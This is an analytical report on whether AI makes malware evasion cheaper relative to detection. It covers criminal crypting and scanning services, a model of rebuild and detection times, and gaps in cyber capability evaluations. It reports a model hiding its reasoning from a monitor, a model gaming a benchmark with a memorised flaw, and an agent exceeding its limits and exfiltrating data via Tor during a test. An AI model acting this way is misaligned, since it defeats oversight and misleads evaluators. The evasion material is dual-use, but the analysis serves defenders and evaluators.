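The reported share of AI-written files is pd + (1 − p)f, where p is the true share, d is the share of AI-written files that the test flags, and f is the share of other files that it wrongly flags. A direct count of 2 per cent for 2021 would therefore require a test that wrongly flags no more than about 2 per cent of malware written by people. None of the methods described above has a published error rate.

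Known samples also fall far short of the claimed half. Microsoft's figure of 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025 comes to about 1.6 billion a year, half of which is more than 800 million. Arctic Wolf's search for files with AI-related traces found just over 22,000 in a year. The claim could still be true, because most AI help leaves no trace and the two companies see different files. But the figure of half cannot come from counting identified samples, and without a published method it is best treated as a guess.

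The better figures lose their qualifications when people repeat them. SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* reports Unit 42's numbers accurately but omits that the records ended in June 2025, so readers would probably assume the result is current. Its headline also refers to a success rate, but Unit 42 never compared that rate with other malware's. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says a campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic wrote that the group had targeted them. A researcher who cites either article instead of the original source will repeat a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

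Estimates of how many attackers use AI do not measure how many use AI-enabled malware. John Hultquist, Google Threat Intelligence Group's chief analyst, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That assumption is plausible, but it includes groups that use a chatbot to translate their emails and then attach a hand-written password stealer.

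## The costs of evasion and detection

If AI does not make evasion cheaper or faster relative to detection, attackers' use of it leaves defenders no worse off in that contest. Each side has several costs, and language models probably affect some much more than others.

### What each side pays for

If an antivirus company starts to detect the fake invoice viewer, the attacker can make another copy that looks different, which has taken almost no effort since the first mutation engines. If products detect that copy too, the attacker has to find out what they are detecting, then redesign that part without breaking the rest of the program. Those two jobs used to take skill and time. Ször and Ferrie estimated that creating a new polymorphic virus took weeks or months.

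An attack also has many costs unrelated to how the code looks. The attacker needs the clerk's address, a convincing email, a server to receive the passwords and a way to turn them into money. Anthropic found that GTG-20006, the espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt detected malware, had also automated much of this work, including registering web domains, setting up servers and sending phishing emails. To reach some of its targets, the group broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels. AI can therefore make attacks cheaper even if it doesn't help malware avoid detection.

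Some attackers hardly need to disguise code. Anthropic describes suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters who broke into companies with stolen login details. One of them automatically downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access keys that developers had left inside. Members of the group also stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks without paying for the model themselves.

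The defender first has to find a sample of the malware. An analyst or a program then writes a detection, checks it against harmless files and sends it to customers' machines. A security vendor can spread the cost of this work over millions of customers. False alarms mostly burden the customers, whose staff have to investigate them and may lose the use of a program they need.

### What evasion cost before language models

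Criminals have long been able to buy counter-antivirus services, which test whether antivirus products detect a file, and crypting services, which disguise a file to make detection less likely. Court records and police statements give prices for both.

Scan4You, which opened in 2009, became one of the largest testing services. Scan4You charged $0.15 for a single scan or $30 a month for 100,000 scans, according to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*. VirusTotal and similar services share the files they receive with antivirus companies. Scan4You promised not to, so its customers were paying partly to keep their samples away from defenders.

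Scan4You also let customers automate their testing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* reports that the developer of Citadel, malware that infected more than 11 million computers, built the service into the Citadel toolkit. Another customer used Scan4You to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from shops in the United States, and one retailer spent about $292 million as a result. In 2018 a judge sentenced the operator, Ruslans Bondars, to 14 years in prison and found a loss of $20.5 billion. These sums include damage that customers' malware might have done even without the testing.

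Smaller sellers offered tools for disguising malware to almost anyone. Goncalo Esteves, who sold such tools from Colchester, England, took £32,000 in more than 800 PayPal payments between 2011 and 2015, or about £40 per payment, according to the National Crime Agency's *Cyber criminal made thousands of pounds with product-testing site for hackers*. Esteves went to prison for two years, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AV Evasion Mastermind Gets Two Years* quotes a police official who thought a legitimate career would probably have paid much better. HSToday reports that two suspects arrested in Romania had allegedly sold disguising services to more than 1,560 criminals, with regular updates and customer support.

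Oleg Koshkin provided a more intensive service to the operator of Kelihos, a network of at least 50,000 hijacked computers. A custom system disguised the Kelihos malware "multiple times each day", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Convicted of Charges Relating to Kelihos Botnet*. A jury convicted Koshkin in 2021, and he received a four-year sentence, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Who Helped Kelihos Malware Evade Detection Sentenced to 4 Years*. SC Media's figure for Koshkin's fee comes from a criminal complaint.

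| Seller | What the customer bought | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan4You | Testing | $0.15 a scan, or $30 a month for 100,000 | Trend Micro |
| Romanian suspects | Testing | $7 to $40 | HSToday |
| Romanian suspects | Disguising | $40 to $300 | HSToday |
| Esteves | Disguising | $7.99 for a month of the basic tool, $90 for a lifetime licence to the better one | National Crime Agency |
| Koshkin | Disguising, several times a day | Nearly $3,000 a month | SC Media |

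If Koshkin's system produced three versions a day, each cost the Kelihos operator about $33. Hortea and Tapiador's working programs cost $0.41 to $0.73 each in model fees. That is 45 to 80 times less, but the prices aren't directly comparable, because Koshkin was paid to get working malware past antivirus products, while nobody tested the model's programs against any. Even $33 was a small expense for the operator of such a large network, who could send one version to many computers.

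The prices also don't show how well the disguises worked. Koshkin's websites advertised that they could make malware undetectable by nearly every major antivirus product, but none of these sources reports how long a disguised file went undetected. The regular updates and several new versions a day suggest that it was often not very long.

Customers of a disguising service shared the cost of redesigning it. If each of the 1,560 customers in the Romanian case paid once, none paid more than $300, but the sellers took in between $62,000 and $468,000, enough to pay for a good deal of programming. Ordinary criminals could therefore buy the service cheaply instead of doing weeks of work themselves, so a language model may save them little.

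An espionage group probably has more to gain. Anthropic writes that such groups have traditionally built their own tools, used them until defenders learned to detect them, and then started again. They would have good reason not to share those tools with a criminal service, so they had to do all the work of each redesign themselves.

Sharing a service to disguise malware also had a drawback for criminals. Files disguised by the same service may carry the same traces, so one detection can catch malware from many customers. Defenders would lose this advantage if each attacker used a model to redesign their tools separately, unless the models' code also shared recognisable features.

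### What happened when police closed the services

On 27 May 2025, authorities from the United States, the Netherlands and Finland seized four web domains and their server. One domain belonged to AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes as one of the largest testing services in the world. Investigators had made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites were for, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. Dutch police also put up a fake login page to warn AVCheck's users.

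Court filings show that many attackers can depend on one supplier. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* quotes the FBI as linking one of the seized disguising services to the developers of the Ryuk ransomware and to at least 37 other investigations across 29 FBI field offices. The article puts the usual price of crypting at $15 to $1,000, depending on how often a customer wants to test. This range seems to mix testing with disguising, so it is hard to compare with the prices in the table. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Dutch authorities announced the arrest of a 33-year-old man suspected of running AVCheck.

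The Scan4You case provides some evidence about whether closing testing services makes evasion more expensive. Trend Micro could track the use of Scan4You because some of the service's checks of web addresses reached Trend Micro's servers. After Scan4You closed in 2017, Trend Micro expected its customers to move to the largest remaining competitor, but saw no considerable growth there. It concluded that most of those customers had stopped using testing services.

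That conclusion is plausible but hard to confirm. Trend Micro was monitoring checks of web addresses, so it could not have distinguished customers who gave up from those who tested files elsewhere or built private tools. Demand for testing survived, since AVCheck was still a major service eight years later.

If attackers use AI agents to test and rebuild malware privately, police could have fewer shared suppliers to shut down. Attackers who rent a commercial model still depend on a company that can cut off their access, as Anthropic did with GTG-20006, but those who run an open model do not. In either case, the agents need some way to find out whether security products detect the malware.

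### How rebuilding time affects a tool's usefulness

An example with invented numbers shows why the speed of redesign matters. An attacker releases a tool, and 24 hours later a detection stops it everywhere. The attacker then spends 72 hours rebuilding the tool, releases the new version, and the cycle repeats. The tool is usable for 24 of every 96 hours, or 25 per cent of the time.

If a detection takes D hours to take effect and the attacker then needs R hours to rebuild the tool, the attacker can use the tool for D / (D + R) of the time. With a 24-hour detection delay and AI agents that rebuild the tool in two hours, this share is 24/26, or 92 per cent. If defenders cut the delay to one hour, it falls to 1/3, or 33 per cent.

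| Detection takes effect after | Rebuilding takes | Tool is usable | New detections in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 72 hours | 25% of the time | About 8 |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 92% | About 28 |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 33% | 240 |
| 1 hour | 72 hours | 1% | About 10 |

The usable share depends only on the ratio of R to D. If an attacker cuts rebuilding time from 72 hours to two, and defenders also become 36 times faster and respond in 40 minutes, the share stays at 25 per cent. But the two sides then go through 270 rounds a month instead of seven or eight, and the side that pays more per round may be unable to keep going.

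Suppose each detection takes an analyst four hours. In the first row of the table, the vendor spends 30 hours a month on this tool. In the second, it spends about 110 hours, although it responds no faster and the attacker can now use the tool nearly all the time. Responding within an hour would take 960 hours of work a month, or about six full-time analysts for a single tool, and an analyst who needs four hours per detection still couldn't finish in one. Defenders can respond that quickly only by automating the work or by writing detections that work on more than one version of the tool.

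The example assumes that every rebuild succeeds. If each attempt takes two hours and only one in four works, a rebuild takes eight hours on average, and the usable share falls from 92 to 75 per cent. A signature for something that the agents never change would stop every attempt. One signature matched all 100 of Hortea and Tapiador's variants, so it would have stopped an attacker who used them one after another.

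Attackers also don't have to wait for a detection before preparing the next version. Kelihos received new disguises several times a day, whether or not products had detected the last one. If a detection took 24 hours to take effect and stopped only one version, the operator would always have had another that worked. A customer who paid for changes to the malware's appearance may therefore have had a usable version close to 100 per cent of the time ten years ago, without AI.

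A usable share matters most to an attacker who needs a tool for months, as spies often do, and less to a thief who may need it only once. Anthropic describes a ShinyHunters intrusion that went from one developer's stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If malware had to stay undetected for those three hours, detection after 24 hours would come too late, but detection after one hour might prevent the theft. The time needed to rebuild the tool afterwards would hardly matter to the thief.

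A new detection may also fail to reach computers that are already infected. GTG-20006 designed some of its programs to freeze security updates on infected computers so that new signatures would not arrive. The detection could then have no effect on those computers until somebody noticed that the updates had stopped.

### Detections that survive rebuilding

The formula assumes that each new version starts out undetected, which is true if the defender has a signature for the old version's text. Suppose instead that the defender's rule blocks any unapproved program that reads the browser's saved passwords. Whether the attacker rebuilds the invoice viewer in two hours or two minutes, each version must still read the passwords, so the rule will stop it. For every version after the first, D and the usable share are effectively zero.

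Few real rules are this reliable. A rule might stop nine in ten attempts to run the tool and miss the rest, perhaps because some customers have turned the rule off or because the tool reaches the passwords in a way the rule does not cover. If the misses are unrelated to the version's age, an attacker whose tool gets past signatures 92 per cent of the time would succeed in about 9 per cent of attempts. An attacker who finds out why the rule misses some attempts could do much better by redesigning the tool's behaviour, though that is usually harder than changing its appearance.

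The formula also leaves out the false alarms that such a broad behavioural rule will raise for each legitimate program nobody has approved yet, such as a new password manager. The rule mainly burdens customers, who have to deal with these alarms, whereas a signature mainly creates work for vendors, who have to replace it.

### Have costs shifted onto defenders?

Anthropic writes that GTG-20006's use of AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders". New detections used to slow attackers down, but Anthropic argues that a capable attacker can now, in theory, get past traditional detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them. In the example's terms, R would be smaller than D, so the tool would be usable more than half the time.

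If Unit 42 is right that AI changes how malware is written but not how it runs, attackers gain little by rebuilding it faster, because behavioural detection that stopped one version will also stop the next.

Anthropic's reasoning is convincing for static detection. Redesign used to be the slow and expensive step, and agents that can do it without a programmer should make it faster.

The evidence does not fully support the word "inverted". To show that the cost has moved from one side to the other, Anthropic would need figures for both, but it publishes neither the group's cost per rebuild nor any defender's cost per detection. It also does not report how long a rebuild takes, so R could be two hours or two days. If R were two days and the detection delay were 24 hours, the tool would be usable only a third of the time, and defenders would still be slowing the group down considerably.

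Before attackers used AI, someone could already test malware against many antivirus products for $30 a month, and ordinary customers paid at most a few hundred dollars to have it disguised. Defenders bore much larger costs than these attackers, which is evidence against the idea that AI reversed a balance that had favoured defenders. The plausible change is limited to groups with private tools, which can now use AI for frequent redesigns that they previously had to do by hand.

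Unit 42's argument also has a gap, because it holds only if rebuilding a tool leaves its behaviour unchanged. That is likely when someone asks a model to rewrite code and keep its function, but GTG-20006's agents were meant to keep rebuilding a tool until products no longer detected it. If a product had flagged the tool's behaviour, the agents would have had to change that behaviour or fail, and neither company's evidence shows whether they ever succeeded in changing it.

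On present evidence, AI has probably made each new signature less useful against a few capable attackers. It is unknown whether AI has made behavioural detection less useful.

### Automating the defender's work

Defenders can also use language models to save time. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes RuleLLM, a system that writes rules for detecting malicious open-source packages. Open-source packages are free, reusable pieces of code that programmers download and build into their own software. Attackers sometimes publish malicious ones, often under names that resemble those of popular packages.

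Experts normally write such rules by hand. Zhang and colleagues found 7,415 existing rules in two common formats, YARA, which describes patterns in files, and Semgrep, which describes patterns in source code. Only 380 of these rules concerned open-source packages.

RuleLLM works in several steps:

1. It extracts each malicious package's code and its description, including the name, version number and other packages it needs.
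2. It groups similar pieces of code, so that the model doesn't write the same rule many times.
3. The model drafts rules for samples from each group, then reviews the drafts and merges those that overlap.
4. An AI agent checks whether each rule compiles. If it doesn't, the agent uses the error message to fix it.

The researchers used 1,633 different malicious packages and 500 of the most popular legitimate ones. RuleLLM produced 763 rules, which caught 91.8 per cent of the malicious packages, and 85.2 per cent of what the rules flagged was malicious. Zhang and colleagues report that RuleLLM did significantly better than the existing tools they compared it with.

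The false alarms are a more serious problem than the 85.2 per cent suggests. If both percentages count packages across the whole test set, the rules caught about 1,500 malicious packages and wrongly flagged about 260 of the 500 legitimate ones. If the researchers averaged over individual rules instead, these counts would be different. Rules that flagged half of the most popular packages would be unusable. A defender could easily remove some of the false alarms by testing every new rule on popular packages and discarding those that flag them, but would still not know how often the remaining rules wrongly flag the many less popular ones.

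These results cover source packages, not programs running on a company's computers, and the models Zhang and colleagues used are now old. Newer models would probably write better rules. However, the rules are static, and some depend on details an attacker can easily change, such as an empty description or a version number of zero. Writing rules faster reduces D, but an attacker who rebuilds the package may still evade them.

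Writing detections faster also shortens only one part of the delay. Suppose defenders in the 24-hour example need 20 hours to find a sample, three to write a detection and one to distribute it. If a model cut the writing time to almost nothing, D would fall to 21 hours, and an attacker who rebuilt in two hours would have a usable tool 91 per cent of the time instead of 92. To gain much, these defenders would have to find the sample sooner. Scan4You's promise of secrecy was meant to prevent that, and private testing by AI agents has the same effect.

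Defenders had already automated some of these steps before language models were widely used. In Microsoft's eight-second check from 2017, the customer's own machine supplied the sample. D is a matter of seconds when a system like this detects a new malicious file, but if the system misses it, the file runs and the delay depends on how soon someone notices the harm.

### The missing figures

D and R, the two most important numbers in the example, are unknown for real AI-rebuilt malware, as is the cost of a successful rebuild. Anthropic may be able to estimate R and the cost from its records of GTG-20006's requests, though publishing them in detail might help other attackers.

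If a security vendor published figures for D, an average would not show that the vendor may stop most versions immediately but miss a few for months. Vendors would also need to report detections based on a file's contents separately from those based on behaviour, since rebuilding should affect them differently. No vendor has reported how many hours of work each detection takes, or how many extra false alarms its customers receive when it releases detections faster.

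The prices criminals pay for services that disguise malware could provide indirect evidence of whether language models have made redesign much cheaper. If they have, those prices should fall, or customers should stop buying the services. The known prices come from different products, sold on different terms over about 15 years, and show no clear trend. Police have now seized the records of several such services, and comparing similar products before and after 2023 would show whether their customers found AI a cheaper alternative.

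## What cyber capability evaluations measure about detection

Researchers who run capability evaluations could supply some of these missing figures, because they control both the AI model and the machines it attacks. These evaluations test what an AI model can do, and companies and governments use the results to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. The main cyber evaluations of 2026 measured whether a model could break into a system, but few measured whether a defender would have noticed.

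### Four kinds of test

The simplest cyber capability evaluations are question sets. They can test what a model knows about detection, such as how an EDR product works, but no security product monitors the model while it answers.

In a "capture the flag" hacking challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such test, ExploitGym, which contains 869 challenges built around known flaws. The model succeeds if it runs its own code on the target and retrieves the flag, and if an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. These rules do not cover detection, so a break-in that would have alerted a security team scores the same as one that would have gone unnoticed.

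A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, and the model has to work its way from one to the next. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds some of the best-known ranges. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* states that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts.

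The fourth kind, the human uplift study, measures how much a model helps a person. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, describes one in which people had up to eight hours to solve hacking challenges with help from chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges. The researchers then gave the same challenges to an AI agent, Claude Code, running models from early 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Both tests used passive targets, so the study does not show whether the people or the agent would have set off an alarm. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future evaluations should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

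### The UK institute's simulated networks

The AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish it. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a network with industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

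In December the AI Security Institute reported on a harder range, "Zero Energy". In its earlier ranges, experts had arranged vulnerabilities into attack chains. Zero Energy's designers reviewed the network's security and did not deliberately leave any way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Range | Model | Runs in which the model finished |
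|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

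EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem, not a failure by the model, stopped GPT-6 Astra's missing run.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the quickest run as 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of $50. It also lists three reasons for caution: the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. The advice is sensible because many real networks are less carefully designed than Zero Energy, and nobody watches them closely either.

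The results are much harder to interpret for a network that defenders monitor. Suppose each step of a 32-step attack independently has the same chance, a, of raising an alert that leads a defender to stop the attack. The attack then goes unstopped through all 32 steps with probability (1 − a)³², which is about 72 per cent if a is 1 per cent, 19 per cent if a is 5 per cent, and 3 per cent if a is 10 per cent. If a is 5 per cent, a model that finishes 30 per cent of runs on an undefended network would finish about 6 per cent on the defended one.

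This fits a claim by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who argue in a study of how to detect AI attackers that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success. But the calculation may overstate defenders' chances, because a careful attacker would avoid the steps most likely to raise an alert. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also expect AI agents to be harder to detect than conventional attackers because agents can vary their behaviour. An alert is also useless if nobody acts on it in time, and a team that takes six hours to respond would have been too late for the quickest Zero Energy run.

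In its post on Mythos Preview, the institute warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, so it planned to build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Its shorter hacking tasks were already becoming too easy. Mythos Preview completed the six longest on every attempt, even with a limit on how much text it could process. Zero Energy separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models, but separated the Astra models from each other only by speed or cost.

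### What companies and outside testers report

AI companies' cyber tests concentrate on finding and exploiting software flaws. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired two older tests, including its internal hacking challenges, because models had become too good at them, and replaced them mainly with harder tests of the same general kind. OpenAI's experts also let Astra work alone on a widely used browser. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. This laboratory test measured whether the attacks worked, not whether a company's security products would have detected them.

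The summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 names four cyber tests on which Mythos 5.1 did much better than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. All four concern finding or exploiting flaws.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) criticised cyber evaluations as ad hoc and lacking any systematic reasoning about the phases of an attack. They proposed examining the whole attack to find what evaluators had missed. Evaluators can easily miss detection avoidance when they test a single phase, because an attacker has to avoid detection in every phase.

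The security company Irregular measured evasion when it tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. One of its test suites has 22 short challenges, each on a single skill. Astra's average success rate was 100 per cent in finding and exploiting flaws, 100 per cent in simulated network attacks and 52 per cent in evasion. It never solved two of the 22 challenges. If the three categories cover the whole suite, both were evasion challenges. The suite must then have had at least five evasion challenges, because never solving two out of four would have limited the average to 50 per cent.

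Evasion appears to have been Astra's weakest skill of the three, at 52 per cent, but that score does not mean Astra would get past a security product half the time. In its summary, OpenAI does not say what kind of detector the challenges used, whether it raised false alarms, or how well a person or an older tool would have done. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, so any commercial product in them could not have contacted its vendor's servers and would probably have detected less than usual.

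A model that can pass an evasion challenge might still be detected during a longer attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular therefore built longer scenarios, and *Introducing SOLVE+* extends Irregular's scoring system to cover them. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59 per cent. The average would be the more useful figure for an attack on a real defender, because a failed first attempt may alert the defender.

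OpenAI has done much more detailed tests of a different kind of evasion, in which Astra tries to hide misbehaviour from the systems that monitor it. In one experiment, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy and counted how many of the successful attacks a monitor caught. A monitor that read only Astra's written reasoning caught all of them at first, but far fewer once the researchers had told Astra about the monitor. Some successful attacks then came with no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

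The decoy experiment's design would suit a test of an EDR product, though the experiment does not show how Astra would do against one. The researchers counted only attacks that worked, compared two layers of monitoring, and checked whether the attacker's knowledge of the monitor made a difference. The actions were harder to disguise than the text, which resembles what researchers have found with malware.

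### How thresholds treat evasion

AI companies set capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, and a model has to meet only one of them:

- The model can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them.
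- Given only a general goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Neither condition mentions avoiding detection. A model can meet the first in a laboratory where no security product is running. The second may require some evasion if "hardened" targets include monitored ones, but OpenAI's wording doesn't specify whether they do.

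A model can therefore reach the Critical level without being good at evasion, and Astra may be an example. OpenAI based its decision largely on how well Astra found and exploited flaws. Astra's score of 52 per cent on evasion did not change that decision, and it should not have, because a model that can break into a fully updated browser is dangerous even if security products catch half the attacks that follow.

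The opposite case, in which a model meets neither condition but can still help malware evade detection, is more troubling. Such a model could keep rebuilding an old password stealer until security products no longer detect it, as GTG-20006's agents were meant to do with that group's tools, without finding an unknown flaw or inventing a new strategy. This gap may seldom matter among the largest models, since a model that good at rebuilding malware would probably be good at finding flaws too. It could matter more for smaller models, which might be able to rework existing malware well before they can break into a browser.

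OpenAI does consider evasion in its plans for safeguards. It asks whether Astra makes it easier to "sustain an intrusion", and it lists evading security controls among the harmful things the model might do without any instruction from a user. These considerations affect how OpenAI protects a model that has already reached the threshold. They do not help identify a model that evades detection well without reaching the threshold.

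OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides its cyber tests into those that inform the assessment of Critical capabilities and "additional informational assessments". If companies start to measure evasion regularly, it will matter which group the results go into.

### What banned accounts asked for

Evaluators can use records of misuse to check whether they are testing the skills that attackers want. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an Anthropic study (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm.

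About 84 per cent of the accounts had used Claude for at least one technique that the catalogue classes as defence evasion, and 67 per cent had used it to develop malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, had used it to move between machines inside a network. Yet cyber ranges mainly test whether a model can move through a network, and hardly any published test covers evasion.

The highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts asked for help with evasion about equally often. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through networks had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted risk nearly as well.

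Technical skill was a poor guide to risk too. The researchers removed skill from the risk score to avoid comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. If the relationship is linear, skill accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation. The number of techniques an account used was no better a guide. One Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, received the maximum risk score of 100 although it used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built a system in which an AI agent carried out many stages of an attack in sequence and decided what to do next. Guru and colleagues conclude that this kind of orchestration, rather than technical skill, now distinguishes high-risk from low-risk users.

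The finding about skill is better supported than the finding about orchestration. The researchers quantified skill, but the ATT&CK catalogue has no category for orchestration, and their argument that orchestration matters relies heavily on GTG-1002. The risk score also counts how much the model contributed, so users who hand a whole attack over to an agent will tend to score higher almost by definition. The sample covers only users whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. The study records what people used the model for but not whether security products detected the results.

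Despite these limits, the study is a good reason not to rely on tests that score isolated code. In such a test, evaluators might ask a model for a malicious program, scan the file and record whether any security product flagged it. This would measure a kind of help that most of the banned users wanted, whether or not it was dangerous, but not what an agent can do with the program.

If one in four of a model's rewrites escapes detection, a test with a single attempt would score the model at 25 per cent. An agent that could check each rewrite and try again would have a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of producing at least one undetected version in ten attempts, if the attempts were independent. They might not be, because a product may recognise something that the model never changes, in which case all ten attempts will fail. A test that lets the agent react to being detected can distinguish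 these two cases, unlike a single-attempt test.

### What an informative test would report

A test of evasion needs a baseline, because attackers could already disguise malware before they had language models. Testers should give the same task to an older automated tool and run its output against the same security products. They should also check that each version of the malware still works. A test without these checks can give misleading results.

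| | Older tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Versions produced | 100 | 100 |
| Versions that still work | 95 | 60 |
| Working versions that pass a file scan | 38 | 42 |
| Working versions that also run without being stopped | 4 | 5 |

Out of every hundred attempts, the model gives the attacker only one more usable program than the older tool, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the versions that work, however, 70 per cent of the model's pass the scan, compared with 40 per cent of the older tool's, so reporting only these percentages would suggest a large advance in evasion. The table also shows which layer stopped each version, so a defender could see that the file scan had become less useful while behavioural detection had not.

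A test also has to count false positives, which a simulated network with no ordinary users cannot produce. A defender that blocked every action would get a perfect score on such a network, even though it would make a real one unusable. Testers therefore need to add normal activity, such as staff installing updates or importing passwords into a password manager, and report how much of it the defences interrupted.

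In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI agent attacks a network without defenders, then the same network with AI defenders. The defenders' deployment ranges from guarding a chokepoint to protecting individual machines. Because the network stays the same, any large difference in the attacker's success should be due to the defenders.

AI defenders would be cheaper than a human team but may be a poor substitute for one. SecurityBrief reports on a security company's benchmark in which AI models look for attacks in real security records. The benchmark measures their accuracy against known events and the cost of detection. The best models fell well short of working as defenders on their own. A range that relied on AI defenders might therefore make an attacking model look more capable than it would be against a good security team.

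Evaluations should report both the time to detection and how far the attacker had got by then. An alert after ten minutes and an alert after five hours both count as detections, but the second might come after the attacker has copied every file. If the testers let the attacker rebuild its tools after each detection, they could also measure how long each rebuild takes, which is one of the two unknown times in the earlier example.

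An attack's dollar cost is easy to report but can mislead, because it leaves out what defenders learn from failed attempts. If a $50 attack goes undetected one time in five, an undetected success costs about $250 on average, which is still very little money. The four failures expected for each success may hurt the attacker more, since each gives the defender a sample to study and a reason to look harder. Most evaluations don't capture this effect because they start every run on a fresh network, where earlier failures have no consequences.

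The most useful version of such a test might be a new human uplift study. Researchers could give some people a model and others only older tools, have both groups attack a defended network, and count how many in each group finished undetected. This would be expensive, and Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests with active defenders are much more complex to build and that their results depend on how skilled the defenders are.

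### Could such a test help attackers?

A test that tells a model whether a product has detected its program, then lets it try again, provides the same feedback that Scan4You sold to criminals. If the test environment leaked, an attacker could use it to improve real malware. A developer who trained a model in the environment could also make the model better at evading detection, deliberately or not.

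The published results carry less risk, if the testers choose them carefully. An attacker would learn almost nothing about how to evade detection from a statement that a model's programs got past three layers of defence in 5 per cent of attempts. The programs themselves, the records of each attempt and the names of the products that failed would help an attacker far more. OpenAI similarly reported Astra's attack on the browser but withheld the product's name and the details of how the attack worked.

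Secrecy also keeps a test valid. On ExploitBench, which uses publicly known flaws, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI concluded that Astra's perfect score on this test might be inflated. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* uses some scenarios that its provider has never made public. But outsiders cannot check a secret test, and both AI companies and security vendors have an interest in how the results look. An independent body could inspect the test privately and confirm that the testers followed their stated method, much as AMTSO does for antivirus laboratories.

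Attackers can already test their malware against security products cheaply, but defenders and governments lack detection figures. There is therefore a strong case for running these tests and publishing overall rates, but only a weak one for releasing the test environment.

Running the tests safely is a separate problem. In July 2026, security monitoring at the AI Security Institute flagged data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent had gone beyond its limits during an evaluation with open internet access and the developer's safety filters turned off. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes.

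Cutting the test network off from the internet is the obvious precaution, but security products would then lose contact with their vendors' servers, and the test would overstate how well a model evades them. A vendor could solve this by installing a copy of its detection service inside the isolated network, but the vendor would have to agree to help with a test that might embarrass it.
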